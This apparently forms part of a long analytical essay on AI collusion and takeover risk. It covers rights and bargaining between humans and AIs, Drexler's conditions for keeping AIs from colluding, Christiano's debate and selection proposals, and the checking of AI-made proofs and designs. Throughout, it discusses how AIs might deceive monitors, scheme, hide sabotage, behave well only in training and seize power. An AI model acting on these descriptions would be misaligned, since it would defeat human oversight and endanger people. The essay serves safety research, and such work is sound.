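One objection to the colonial analogy is that colonizers mostly fought each other. Britain and France were at war for much of the eighteenth century, in North America and India as well as in Europe. If AIs behaved like that, humans would have many chances to play one side against the other.

However, the rivals cooperated against weaker countries when it suited them. European powers divided most of Africa in the late nineteenth century without going to war with each other. In 1900, eight countries sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer uprising, and within twenty years they had fought on opposite sides in the First World War.

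Local allies also tended to lose even when the colonizers fought each other. For decades the Iroquois confederacy bargained with both Britain and France, and each had reason to treat it well while the other was nearby. Britain then defeated France, which gave up nearly all its territory on the North American mainland in 1763. Although the Iroquois were allies of the British, they lost most of their bargaining power because they could no longer threaten to change sides.

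Siam, now Thailand, was one exception. It stayed independent partly because Britain and France both preferred a neutral country between their colonies, although it had to give up territory to each. Humans might hope to be useful to rival AIs in a similar way, but Britain and France had many other places to expand, and neither needed Siam's land badly enough to risk a war over it.

History therefore supports a limited version of the proposal better than an ambitious one. The Iroquois gained decades from the rivalry, and humans could achieve a great deal in that time if they used it to learn how to build aligned AI. Humans also have an advantage that no colonized people had, because they build the AIs and can at first switch them off. If they waited for the AIs' rivalry to end by itself, they would probably face a single winner or a coalition.

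### Giving AIs rights

Salib and Goldstein want humans to offer AIs something more valuable than a reward for informing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* models humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other, with illustrative payoffs. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack humans |
|---|---|---|
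| **Humans ignore AIs** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| **Humans attack AIs** | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Salib and Goldstein partly blame the law, which treats an AI as its company's property. The company has strong reason to replace the AI with a better-aligned one. Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything.

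A law against deleting AIs would be a fragile solution. If it made humans treat obedient AIs better, and so shifted 1,500 from humans to the AIs, the AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, and humans would keep 3,500. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs the 1,000 they need without falling below the 3,000 they would get by ignoring them. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, since everything the AIs gained from it would come from humans.

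Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that can benefit both sides. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Suppose an AI sells a vaccine for computing time. Without a court, a buyer who takes the vaccine and withholds the computing time has a payoff of 5, while an honest buyer has a payoff of 3. If the AI can sue, damages and legal costs reduce the dishonest buyer's payoff to 2, so the buyer does better by honoring the deal. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack. But they could trade repeatedly. Each side gains 3 per trade, so after 1,667 trades it has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

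That total ignores the possibility that trade will end early. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades worth 3,000 in all, so attacking is better. With these payoffs, trading is better only if the chance that each trade is the last is below 0.06%.

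A known end date for trade would be worse. Filan asked Salib what would happen if both sides expected AIs to become far stronger than humans and take everything. Humans would want to strike before that day, and the AIs would want to strike before the humans did, so war would start at once. Trade could bring the day closer if the AIs used the computers they earned to become better at fighting. Salib agreed that a predictable war would ruin the scheme and said that people should be "medium worried" about it. He added that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources with little military resistance, but finds it cheaper to buy the country's coffee.

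Even if trade goes well, humans and AIs end up in an assurance game, in which mutual attack is still a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting rights would show the AIs that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player, so it does not show whether rights would make AIs more likely to inform on each other. Rights might do this by letting an AI with a bank account keep the reward it earns, which makes the human offer more valuable. They might also do it by giving the AI something to lose, so that courts can fine it for taking part in a plot and shutdown is not the only penalty. But AIs with money can also bribe each other to keep quiet. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, and would require them to keep records of how they use computing power.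 In a contest between unaligned AIs, those restrictions would matter at least as much as the rights.

### Bargaining without a court

Salib and Goldstein do not expect rights to restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers AIs that strong and finds that they might still leave humans something. Thompson assumes that these AIs do not care about people but want goods that people produce.

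In one of Thompson's models, several superintelligences each control a territory, and humans can move their production from one to another. The local AI can take everything, after which many people leave, or it can skim a smaller amount each year. Suppose taking everything would get it 100 this year and 20 in every later year, while skimming would get it 40 every year. Skimming is at least as good if the AI values next year's income at 75% or more of this year's. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they have no natural lifespan.

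In this model, competition between AIs protects humans without any AI having to inform on another. But Thompson notes that if the AIs collude, humans may have nowhere to go, which would leave them under a monopoly. He argues that a patient monopolist would still tax people instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. If humans made only what they needed to survive, even an AI with only one chance to steal would find little to take, and might have to pay in advance for anything more.

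All these results depend on humans being the best available producers. Suppose the AI could replace them with robots that earned it 50 a year from the same land and mines. Taking everything would then bring in 100 at once and 50 a year afterwards, which is better than 40 a year no matter how patient the AI is.

Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, replies with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of income, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. An AI could likewise hire humans for work that it does better itself, if its own time is valuable enough. Filan objected that humans might be worth hiring only at a wage too low to live on, and that explaining the work to them might take more effort than it is worth. Salib accepted that either could happen.

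Even if Thompson is right, humans might not like the results. He accepts that his reasoning also applies to a slave-owner who feeds and educates slaves so that they produce more. His argument gives some reason to doubt that collusion would lead to extinction, but people would still have lost control permanently.

### The city ruled by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why the laws AIs need among themselves would also protect humans, as a more hopeful view holds. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property and still take everything that belongs to humans. In the same way, a farmer takes eggs from his hens without worrying that his neighbors will consider him a thief, and people did not respect the property of dodos.

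They compare human control of superintelligences to a city whose founders put mice in charge. By law, the mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody could predict when the human residents would stop obeying or what government they would set up instead, but one can be fairly sure the mice would not stay in charge, because they lack the abilities to keep power.

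The comparison is convincing if AIs are as far above us as we are above mice, but less so if they are only somewhat better than people at coordinating. Such AIs might be unable to inspect each other's minds, and would have to deal with many strangers in a large economy. People in that situation rely on formal law, because reputation works best in small communities where everyone meets repeatedly. If AIs relied on human courts to settle their disputes, they would have a reason not to destroy those courts.

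Weaker AIs might also hesitate to join in robbing humans. Once the group has decided that the strong may take from the weak, an AI that ranks nineteenth out of twenty has some reason to worry that it could be next. The city of mice has only two kinds of residents, so the humans there never have to worry that other humans will reclassify them as mice. But the weaker AIs' worry protects people only while AIs cannot draw a reliable line between themselves and us, and mutual inspection would help them draw it.

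How much humans could demand in a bargain also depends on how much damage they could do. If they had a 1% chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, both sides would prefer any division that gave humans between 0.8% and 20.8%. If the same war destroyed only a thousandth, humans could not expect more than about 1.1%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest preparing ways to make an AI victory more destructive, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs more than people, because most people's computers use ordinary chips. One percent of the universe would still be an enormous amount for humanity, but the AIs would have to keep honoring the bargain after they became strong enough to break it.

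### Making human promises credible

Humans could pay unaligned AIs for honest work without changing the law, much as in proposals for deals with early schemers. But a company that promises an AI computing time can break its promise, and the AI cannot sue. Salib points out that if an AI kept money in a digital wallet, the company that owned the AI would own the money too.

Contract and property rights would make such a promise more credible, because a company would have to defy a court to break it. A government could still change the law later, or tax AIs so heavily that their rights were worthless. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property without the vote, since governments that robbed them would lose the benefits of trade. The AIs would be relying on humans to keep believing that robbing them would also sacrifice those benefits.

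AIs would have particular reason to doubt human promises if the AIs were growing stronger. People who expect to be weaker than AIs in ten years may decide to break their promises now, while they still can. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. An AI that understood the trap would worry about human promises even if it believed the people making them were sincere.

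The contest itself makes it harder for AIs to trust human offers. Humans have good reasons to deceive AIs with fake plots that test which ones inform, but an AI that knows about these tests may suspect that an offer of payment is another one. The humans could reduce this suspicion by never using false promises of payment in a test and by always paying genuine informers, including those who report a fake plot, but the tests would then lose some of the surprise that makes them useful.

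Humans could avoid many of these difficulties by rewarding the AIs promptly, and keeping a long series of small promises could also earn them a reputation for honesty. That reputation would be weaker evidence that they would keep a very large promise, such as a share of the universe once they have learned to build aligned AI, because by then they would no longer need the AIs' help. An AI that gave up a takeover for that share would have to trust people who had never been so strongly tempted to break a promise.

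## Selecting and separating AIs so that they do not collude

Rewards and bargains protect humans only if the AIs accept them, and an AI that expects to win a takeover has little reason to accept. But humans act first, and Drexler and Christiano each propose a defense that uses this advantage. Drexler would arrange the AIs so that colluding is very hard, and Christiano would train them until they were good at exposing each other.

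### Six conditions that hinder a plot

Drexler has held his view since about 1990, when he explained it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it. He tells the story in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he also reprints the argument and regrets the delay in publishing it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he listed five conditions that make collusion harder, and in a 2022 restatement he added a sixth, limited communication.

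| Condition | How it hinders a plot | Why builders might want it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| There are many AIs | More of them have to agree | Several proposals are better than one |
| One informer can stop the plot | Partial agreement is useless | Independent critics catch poor answers |
| The AIs differ in training, goals and role | They have less in common | Designers and critics have opposed jobs |
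| The AIs can communicate very little | They cannot exchange promises | Parts that depend less on each other are easier to manage |
| Each AI does one task and remembers nothing afterwards | None can return a favor | An AI that does not change gives steadier results |
| Each AI knows little about its circumstances | It cannot tell who else is involved | Training for a task requires only information about that task |

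The last column is important to Drexler's case, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety measure that also improves their product.

In the desalination example, A might know little besides chemistry and fluid mechanics. B, trained separately on records of machines that failed, gets the drawings without learning who made them. It lists the faults it finds, and engineers then reset it to the state it was in before it saw the design. B may still be unaligned, but if it lets a bad valve through, it won't know what the valve is for, whether C will do the same, or whether anyone will return the favor. A and B also can't get into the habit of tolerating each other, as the cookie thieves in Christiano's example could, because B doesn't remember their earlier encounters.

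### How to make an AI that knows very little

Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) describes one way to produce such specialists. MDL, or "minimum description length", measures how briefly something can be specified. Developers start with an AI that can already improve other AIs, and ask it for the smallest possible system that can still learn well. This removes most facts about the world, because they take up space and the small system can learn them later. A learner that has never seen Chinese can't work out its vocabulary by thinking alone, however intelligent it is. This should also remove specific plans, since a plan to seize a power grid, for example, contains many facts that aren't needed for learning in general.

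The developers then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner a single field and control what it reads. One copy might become brilliant at designing hypersonic aircraft without knowing any human language or politics. The developers can shrink each copy a second time to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from the same saved state for every task.

The AI doing the shrinking is itself untrusted and could hide a plan inside something useful. Drexler argues that the process can replace a suspiciously complicated part with a new, compact one that does the same job, without anyone having to understand the old one. He also assumes that AIs will be able to improve other AIs before they become dangerous, or that developers can go back to an earlier saved version and arrange this. If that assumption is wrong, the first step of the method relies on a dangerous AI.

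Drexler also admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much an AI could infer from ordinary samples of knowledge about the world. The tasks themselves convey information too. The specification for a desalination plant, for example, would probably include the price of electricity and the standard sizes of pipes, which reveal something about the society that wants the water. He also acknowledges that safe components could combine into an unsafe whole.

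Some jobs also need broad knowledge, such as translation, which requires understanding sports, history and people's motives. In 2019 Drexler used machine translation to argue that an AI can know a great deal and still do only one bounded task, because training has shaped it for that task. That seems true of the translation systems he had in mind. But his argument relies on limiting what the AI tries to do instead of what it knows, and builders have a harder time checking what an AI tries to do.

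### One arrangement that works

Drexler claims only that some arrangement prevents collusion. A commenter on the 2022 post objected that copies of a model might collude, that models on the internet can contact each other, and that language models have all read much the same text. Drexler replied by translating each point into logical notation. The commenter had shown that *some* set of models, or *some* channel of communication, could cause trouble, which Drexler had never denied.

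The commenter found that standard unhelpful. He had meant that copies would probably collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it, not that well-behaved copies were impossible. He argued that people deciding what to work on need to know which approach is likely to succeed. Drexler agreed that likelihood of success needed weighing, but thought that work on groups of AIs would complement work on making a single AI trustworthy. He added that alignment research usually aims for an AI that people can trust by itself, or in a system made up entirely of its copies, and that this seemed to him strictly riskier than anything he had suggested.

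Christiano (2022) makes a related complaint in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says Yudkowsky is appropriately open to the idea that future AIs will find *some* way to cause trouble, but is much less willing to suppose that future researchers will find *some* way to make a promising method work. This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects a whole family of designs because one of them fails.

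Builders need good tests to recognize an arrangement that prevents collusion. Suppose that 10 out of 100 arrangements prevent collusion, and all 10 pass the tests. If half of the other 90 also pass, because their AIs behave well until the stakes are real, then an arrangement that passes has only about an 18% chance of preventing collusion. If only one in twenty of those 90 passes, the chance is about 69%. Two people could therefore fully accept Drexler's logic and still disagree about whether to build anything, because they disagree about how reliable the tests are.

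Some of his conditions depend less on such tests than others do. Builders can count the AIs, keep their computers apart and erase their memories without knowing what any of them wants. But they can't see directly whether two networks have different goals, so they have to judge mainly from behavior, which an AI could adjust to hide its goals.

### Copies and shared reading

Drexler accepts that copies collude in a trivial sense, since they give the same answer to the same question, including the same lie. Copies might also give different answers that support each other's deceptions. For some purposes, then, builders should count twenty copies as one source of information. But copies can't agree on a plan that depends on new facts if they can't share those facts, and without a common clock they would struggle to coordinate the timing of their actions.

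He was also fairly relaxed about language models that learn from much the same text. If they all know too much about their situation, one of his six conditions no longer helps, but the other five remain. However, the conditions may fail together. If each one alone has a 70% chance of preventing collusion and their failures are independent, all six fail less than 0.1% of the time. But a company that sells one large, general model, connects it to the internet and lets it remember its customers has weakened four conditions at once: difference, limited communication, forgetfulness and ignorance. If those four fail, the remaining two will both fail 9% of the time.

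In 2022 Drexler had a further reason to be hopeful about language models. Developers had trained them mainly to predict text, and he thought they could simulate an agent without being one. Prompts, the written instructions that a model receives, could make a single model play many different, short-lived characters. But the same network produces every character, so they all share whatever underlying tendencies it has. Developers have also since put much more effort into training these models to carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes it less safe to assume that the models have no aims of their own.

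### Will companies keep the parts separate?

One commenter on the 2022 post thought that focused systems could be powerful enough, but careless researchers would build a general system first. He guessed that finding focused systems would take more than 100 times the resources going into general ones. Another critic of Drexler pointed out that large technology companies are openly trying to create general agents.

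Drexler answers this with what he calls the open agency model, which is meant for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, that need many skills over a long time. Organizations have good reasons to separate the people who plan, decide, carry out the work and audit it in such projects. He argues that merging these roles into one opaque process would be expensive and would only appear simpler. In the 2025 essay, AIs compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other competing AIs, specialized agents carry out the steps, and other systems report on the results.

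This is a good argument for separate roles, but Drexler warns that dividing the labor does not mean dividing the competence. A company could adopt his whole structure and satisfy the auditors by putting a copy of its best model in every position, without making the AIs any more different from one another. To get real differences, it would have to train several strong models in different ways or buy some from competitors, even when one model was better at everything. The business reasons in the table's last column therefore favor opposed roles much more than they favor different models.

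Drexler's recent work puts even less emphasis on AIs as separate characters. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of articles, treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows, without independent agents with their own agendas. Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 441*, presents this as a move from single systems to an ecology and stresses the institutions people would need to direct it. But *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a sympathetic guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that Drexler has said too little about when people might still want agents and how economic power will concentrate. If most customers want agents and two or three companies supply them, there may be little variety among the AIs available to build with.

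Yudkowsky objected to giving AIs opposed roles at all. If people had to try something like this, he would prefer a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, and he would stop the project if it began to reason about minds. He guessed that this would still be doomed, but much safer than using several AIs that spy on each other, because AIs that look for deception have to understand minds, other AIs and lying. An AI that criticizes machine designs could do without some of this knowledge, since a valve that fails after ten years is a fault whether or not anyone intended it. It is harder to see how an AI could audit a plan, or argue against another AI before human judges, without learning a lot about deception.

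### How many AIs a plot needs

Another commenter doubted that larger numbers make collusion harder. He cited the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who write in *The Dictator's Handbook* that new dictators purge their inner circle because a large one makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that informers endanger large conspiracies even among people, and that builders could make AIs so different that they would almost certainly fail to agree. The commenter accepted that there were examples on both sides.

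Both can be right, because the effect of adding AIs depends on how many a plot needs. Suppose each AI independently has a 30% chance of being willing to join. The chance that all are willing is about 0.24% with five AIs and less than one in ten billion with twenty. But if any five AIs are enough and the others can't stop them, the chance that enough are willing rises from 0.24% with five AIs to 76% with twenty. Adding AIs protects people only if a single honest one can still prevent the harm, so builders have to meet Drexler's second condition before they can benefit from the first.

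Drexler has convinced the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, that people could make collusion very unlikely, but Dalrymple thinks this requires large groups of AIs and careful design. In an unconstrained game between two AIs, he sides with Yudkowsky and thinks the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the AIs become more superintelligent. He did not calculate this probability, but his judgment fits the conditions in the table because two is the smallest possible number of players, the players are often copies, and each sees everything the other says.

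He also suggests giving AIs jobs in which they can affect only how quickly an answer arrives. Some computer programs solve hard planning problems by ruling out whole groups of possibilities at a time. An AI that guesses well where to look first can save such a program years of computing, but the program still proves that the final answer is right. Bad guesses would waste time without making the answer wrong, so the AI could contribute little to a conspiracy. The method works only for problems that people can state precisely enough for a program to prove the answer.

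### Selecting AIs that compete

Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky and many of his opponents pay too much attention to what AIs would gain by cooperating. He argues that realistic proposals can mostly do without such incentives. Developers can use gradient descent, the step-by-step training method described earlier, to search until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Similarly, shepherds breed from dogs that leave sheep alone rather than offering dogs an incentive to do so.

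Suppose half the versions of B attack every bad design and win 60% of their contests with A, while the other half spare A and win 40%. If each type spreads in proportion to its wins, the lenient type falls from half to about 0.03% after twenty rounds. Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of breeding a population, but it pushes in the same direction. As with the cookie thieves, the lenient versions are selected against even if they hope for later favors.

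Christiano uses this to divide Yudkowsky's argument into the claim that the AIs would cooperate with each other and the claim that the activities people can check, and can therefore select for, would not work as checks and balances. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky needs both claims and obscures this by switching between them. He allows that he may have misunderstood, and that point 35 of "AGI Ruin" may be aimed at weaker proposals that people make on the internet.

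He also expects early AIs to be poor at the kind of cooperation Yudkowsky describes. Their networks will be messy, so they will have to judge themselves and each other from behavior, using much the same tools as humans. If so, developers will have some time to select for competition before the AIs have better grounds for trusting each other.

Christiano's defense concerns his own designs, which used AIs that aim only at an immediate result, such as winning the present argument. It doesn't automatically extend to rival superintelligences with plans of their own. In his essay on Arbital, he broadly agreed that nobody should combine several AIs with conflicting long-term goals and count on them to do anything except pursue some mixture of those goals, though he did not think anyone was seriously suggesting this.

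### Debate

The best-known contest of this kind is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs, usually copies of one model, give different answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training strengthens whatever helped it win. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

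If A claims that its desalination plant is safe, B can point to one valve and say it will crack under pressure, without having to explain the whole design. If A disagrees, B can point to the calculation that A got wrong, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

The 2018 paper supports this hope with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time can settle the questions known as NP, whose answers are quick to check once supplied, if one AI offers a proof. If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can settle all the questions in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is believed to be much larger. The paper also reports a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify pictures of handwritten digits from only six pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random,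 and 88.9% of the time when two debating AIs chose them.

Later experiments used language models. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but that results on other tasks were mixed compared with a judge answering alone. Both experiments tested whether debate helps the judge when the debaters really compete, and neither gave the debaters the chance to gain from a joint takeover.

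Within the game, the debaters have almost nothing to gain from helping each other, since one side's win is the other side's loss. Christiano had already proposed nearly opposed goals of this sort in 2015, noting that the opposition is not perfect because two players might both do well if they could change the set-up of the game. Like rewards for finding sabotage, debate opposes only the AIs' scores, so an AI with goals for the wider world might be willing to lose to get a harmful design approved.

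Yudkowsky also expects that AIs powerful enough to be useful will be powerful enough to manipulate the judge, which would make debate pointless. Christiano thinks this may or may not be true. He would expect AIs to become superhuman at research sooner than at persuasion, because developers would train them mainly for research, give them tools made for it, and have many of them work together, whereas a debater trying to deceive the judge often has to work alone. But this depends on developers not also making their AIs good at persuasion for other reasons, such as selling things.

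### Competing until it counts

The most serious difficulty for Christiano's defense is an AI that competes hard throughout training and colludes only when a takeover is possible. In the contest between versions of B, such an AI wins the same 60% as the honest type, so the contest does not select against it.

Christiano himself provides much of the basis for this objection. In the essay that defends selection by training, he agrees with Yudkowsky that a very wide range of motives would lead sufficiently capable AIs to score well in training, because scoring well is how an AI keeps its influence. In 2015 he also considered whether training that does not itself favor collusion might produce an AI that favors it, although he saw little reason then to think this plausible. Training selects for behavior, and AIs with quite different aims can behave alike as long as doing so serves those aims.

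One reply, from a defender of Drexler in the discussion of the 2022 post, is that each AI gets only a question, with no context, and can't tell whether its answer will have real effects or just lead to another adjustment in training. The defender also argued that even wondering whether to deceive takes up capacity the AI could have used to answer better, so training should gradually remove the machinery for such thoughts.

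This uncertainty matters more during training than afterwards. Suppose the treacherous version of B mistakes 1% of its training contests for real opportunities and spares A in those. Its win rate falls only from 60% to 59.8%, but after 1,000 rounds its share of the total falls from half to about 3%. If it makes the mistake once in 10,000 contests, its share after 1,000 rounds is still 49%. So training removes the AIs that are bad at recognizing their opportunity and leaves those that collude only when they are almost certain. Such an AI would be so cautious that it missed many real opportunities, which gives some protection, but it would need only one successful takeover.

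After training, a mistake no longer changes the AI, and its uncertainty affects its behavior only through its incentives. In the model of twenty AIs, this was rarely enough to prevent collusion without heavy penalties for failing tests.

The argument about wasted capacity is plausible for a small specialist that answers questions about valves. It is less plausible for a general system, which may need to reason about people's intentions and its own situation to do its job. In that case, the machinery for deciding whether to deceive would be in constant use for other purposes, so training would not tend to remove it.

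Training also differs from reality in a way that developers can't easily remove. They can fill the training contests with faulty valves, but can hardly include a design that would really bring about a takeover, because they don't know how to make one and wouldn't want it to exist. An AI that understood the field well enough to recognize such a design would have good evidence that the case was real. Drexler's narrow specialists might not recognize it, since they would know about valves but not about how to seize power. Separating AIs, as Drexler proposes, and selecting them, as Christiano proposes, therefore work better together than either does alone, although separation gets harder as the AIs' jobs get broader.

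*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on an AI trained by debate to do research inside the company. The developer must show that the AI has become good at debating, that being good at debating means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once it is at work, and that the work can tolerate some errors. An AI that was waiting for a chance to collude would violate the third requirement. The paper proposes to keep training the AI while it works, so that training penalizes a change in its behavior. This is reasonable when the work consists of thousands of small decisions and the developers can find and correct a bad one, but no one would be left to correct a decision that led to a takeover.

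## Whether humans could check and use the technology they are given

People will eventually receive a design that no human could have produced, and they will have to decide whether to build it, however well they reward, select and separate the AIs. In the desalination example, B and C may have reported every fault they noticed, or they may have agreed to leave one in. The drawings would look the same in both cases, so people need another way to find out whether they can rely on the design.

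### Checking and inventing

In point 30 of "AGI Ruin", which MIRI published, Yudkowsky claims that no output of an AI is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. He argues that an AI that surpasses people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't retrace its search. Its designs also take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't foresee the consequences by inspecting them. If people could follow every effect of an AI's plan in advance, Yudkowsky argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He adds that they couldn't be sure of foreseeing every effect even if the plan came from an equally clever human who was trying to fool them.

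Christiano calls this view of checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he cites practical experience of research and development and says that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. He describes his list of disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and Yudkowsky doesn't offer much evidence on this point either.

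One of Yudkowsky's own illustrations could support both of them. He writes that people in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner would not have understood why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. But they could have built it and felt the cold air. They could not have found out what the refrigerant would do to the atmosphere. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant around 1930 didn't find out either, and chemists worked out only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. People can often easily check that a machine does what they asked for, but it is much harder to rule out other effects.

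Christiano's experience also comes mostly from inventors who were not trying to hide anything. Their mistakes can turn up anywhere, including where inspectors normally look, but a saboteur puts a flaw where it expects nobody to look. Checking an untrusted AI's work would therefore be harder than ordinary research suggests. The contest between AIs is meant to make up for this by having people only confirm the faults that B or C reports, which is the task for which Christiano's claim is most plausible.

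In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes having AI check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. It reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. The proposal needs this division of labor, in which AI finds the mistakes and a human verifies them. However, the example does not show how many mistakes the AI missed, and the AI had no reason to hide any.

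### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the easiest outputs to check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. The check is equally reliable whether a person or an unaligned AI wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what they intended, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

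OpenAI provided a large test of this in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

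About 42% of the main results in the manuscripts OpenAI released came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so checking the rest depended on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

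OpenAI had been more careful with a much smaller release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. With hundreds of papers, the model's output grew faster than anyone could check it. Some papers were also hard to read. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favorite problems. If these papers had come from an AI suspected of sabotage, people would have had good reason to use only the results with Lean proofs.

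Even a Lean proof covers less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The false proof factored the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem, even though the written argument was still wrong.

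Bastounis and his co-authors found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the bound stated in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five because it uses a different argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

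A mismatch between the written argument and the Lean proof matters little to someone who needs only the theorem, but it matters more to engineers who read the argument to learn why a method works and apply the idea elsewhere. An unaligned AI could attach a misleading explanation to a true theorem, and Lean would not detect it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating ordinary mathematical writing faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

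Most useful technology can't be fully checked by verifying a proof. A computer could verify a proof that a desalination plant's controller never closes two particular valves at once, but the proof would be about a mathematical model of the plant. Somebody would still have to find out whether the real pipes and valves behaved like the model.

### Software, machines and medicines

Software is the closest of these to mathematics. Engineers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification, assuming that the hardware works correctly. AIs could make such proofs practical for much larger programs. Without a proof, people have to rely on tests, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations most programs might encounter. If a program misbehaves for just one value of a 64-bit number, a computer that tries a billion values a second would need up to 585 years to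 find that value.

Tests can also fail because the product detects them. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it lasted. Outside researchers had become suspicious after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, which is encouraging because people caught the fraud without reading the software. But the cars polluted more whenever they were driven normally, whereas a technology designed by an AI could misbehave only once, when it was too late to respond.

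Even if people can show that a chip's design is right, they still have to make sure that the factory followed it.

People have to test drugs and materials by experiment, and some effects take years to appear. To be 95% confident that fewer than one valve in a thousand will fail each year, engineers need about 3,000 valve-years without a failure, such as 300 valves running for ten years. That calculation assumes that failures happen at random and that old valves are as reliable as new ones. If A has designed the valves to last eleven years and then break, the ten-year test will finish without a failure. Engineers can heat or stress a part to age it faster, but only if they know which kind of aging to imitate.

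People can limit the damage by building one plant first and keeping the old water supply. This works well against a flaw that harms only the plant it is in, but poorly against one that has no effect until half the world's cities have bought the machine.

### Methods for aligning AI

Alignment methods are harder to check than any of these, and they are what many people most want from the AIs. A drug trial can at least measure whether patients recover. But if people use an AI's method to train a more powerful AI, they need to know what the new AI will do when it no longer has to obey them, and they can't safely test that.

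*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) indicates how much people can check now. In the study, AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattering users. The researchers could score the proposals because public benchmarks already measured these failures. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

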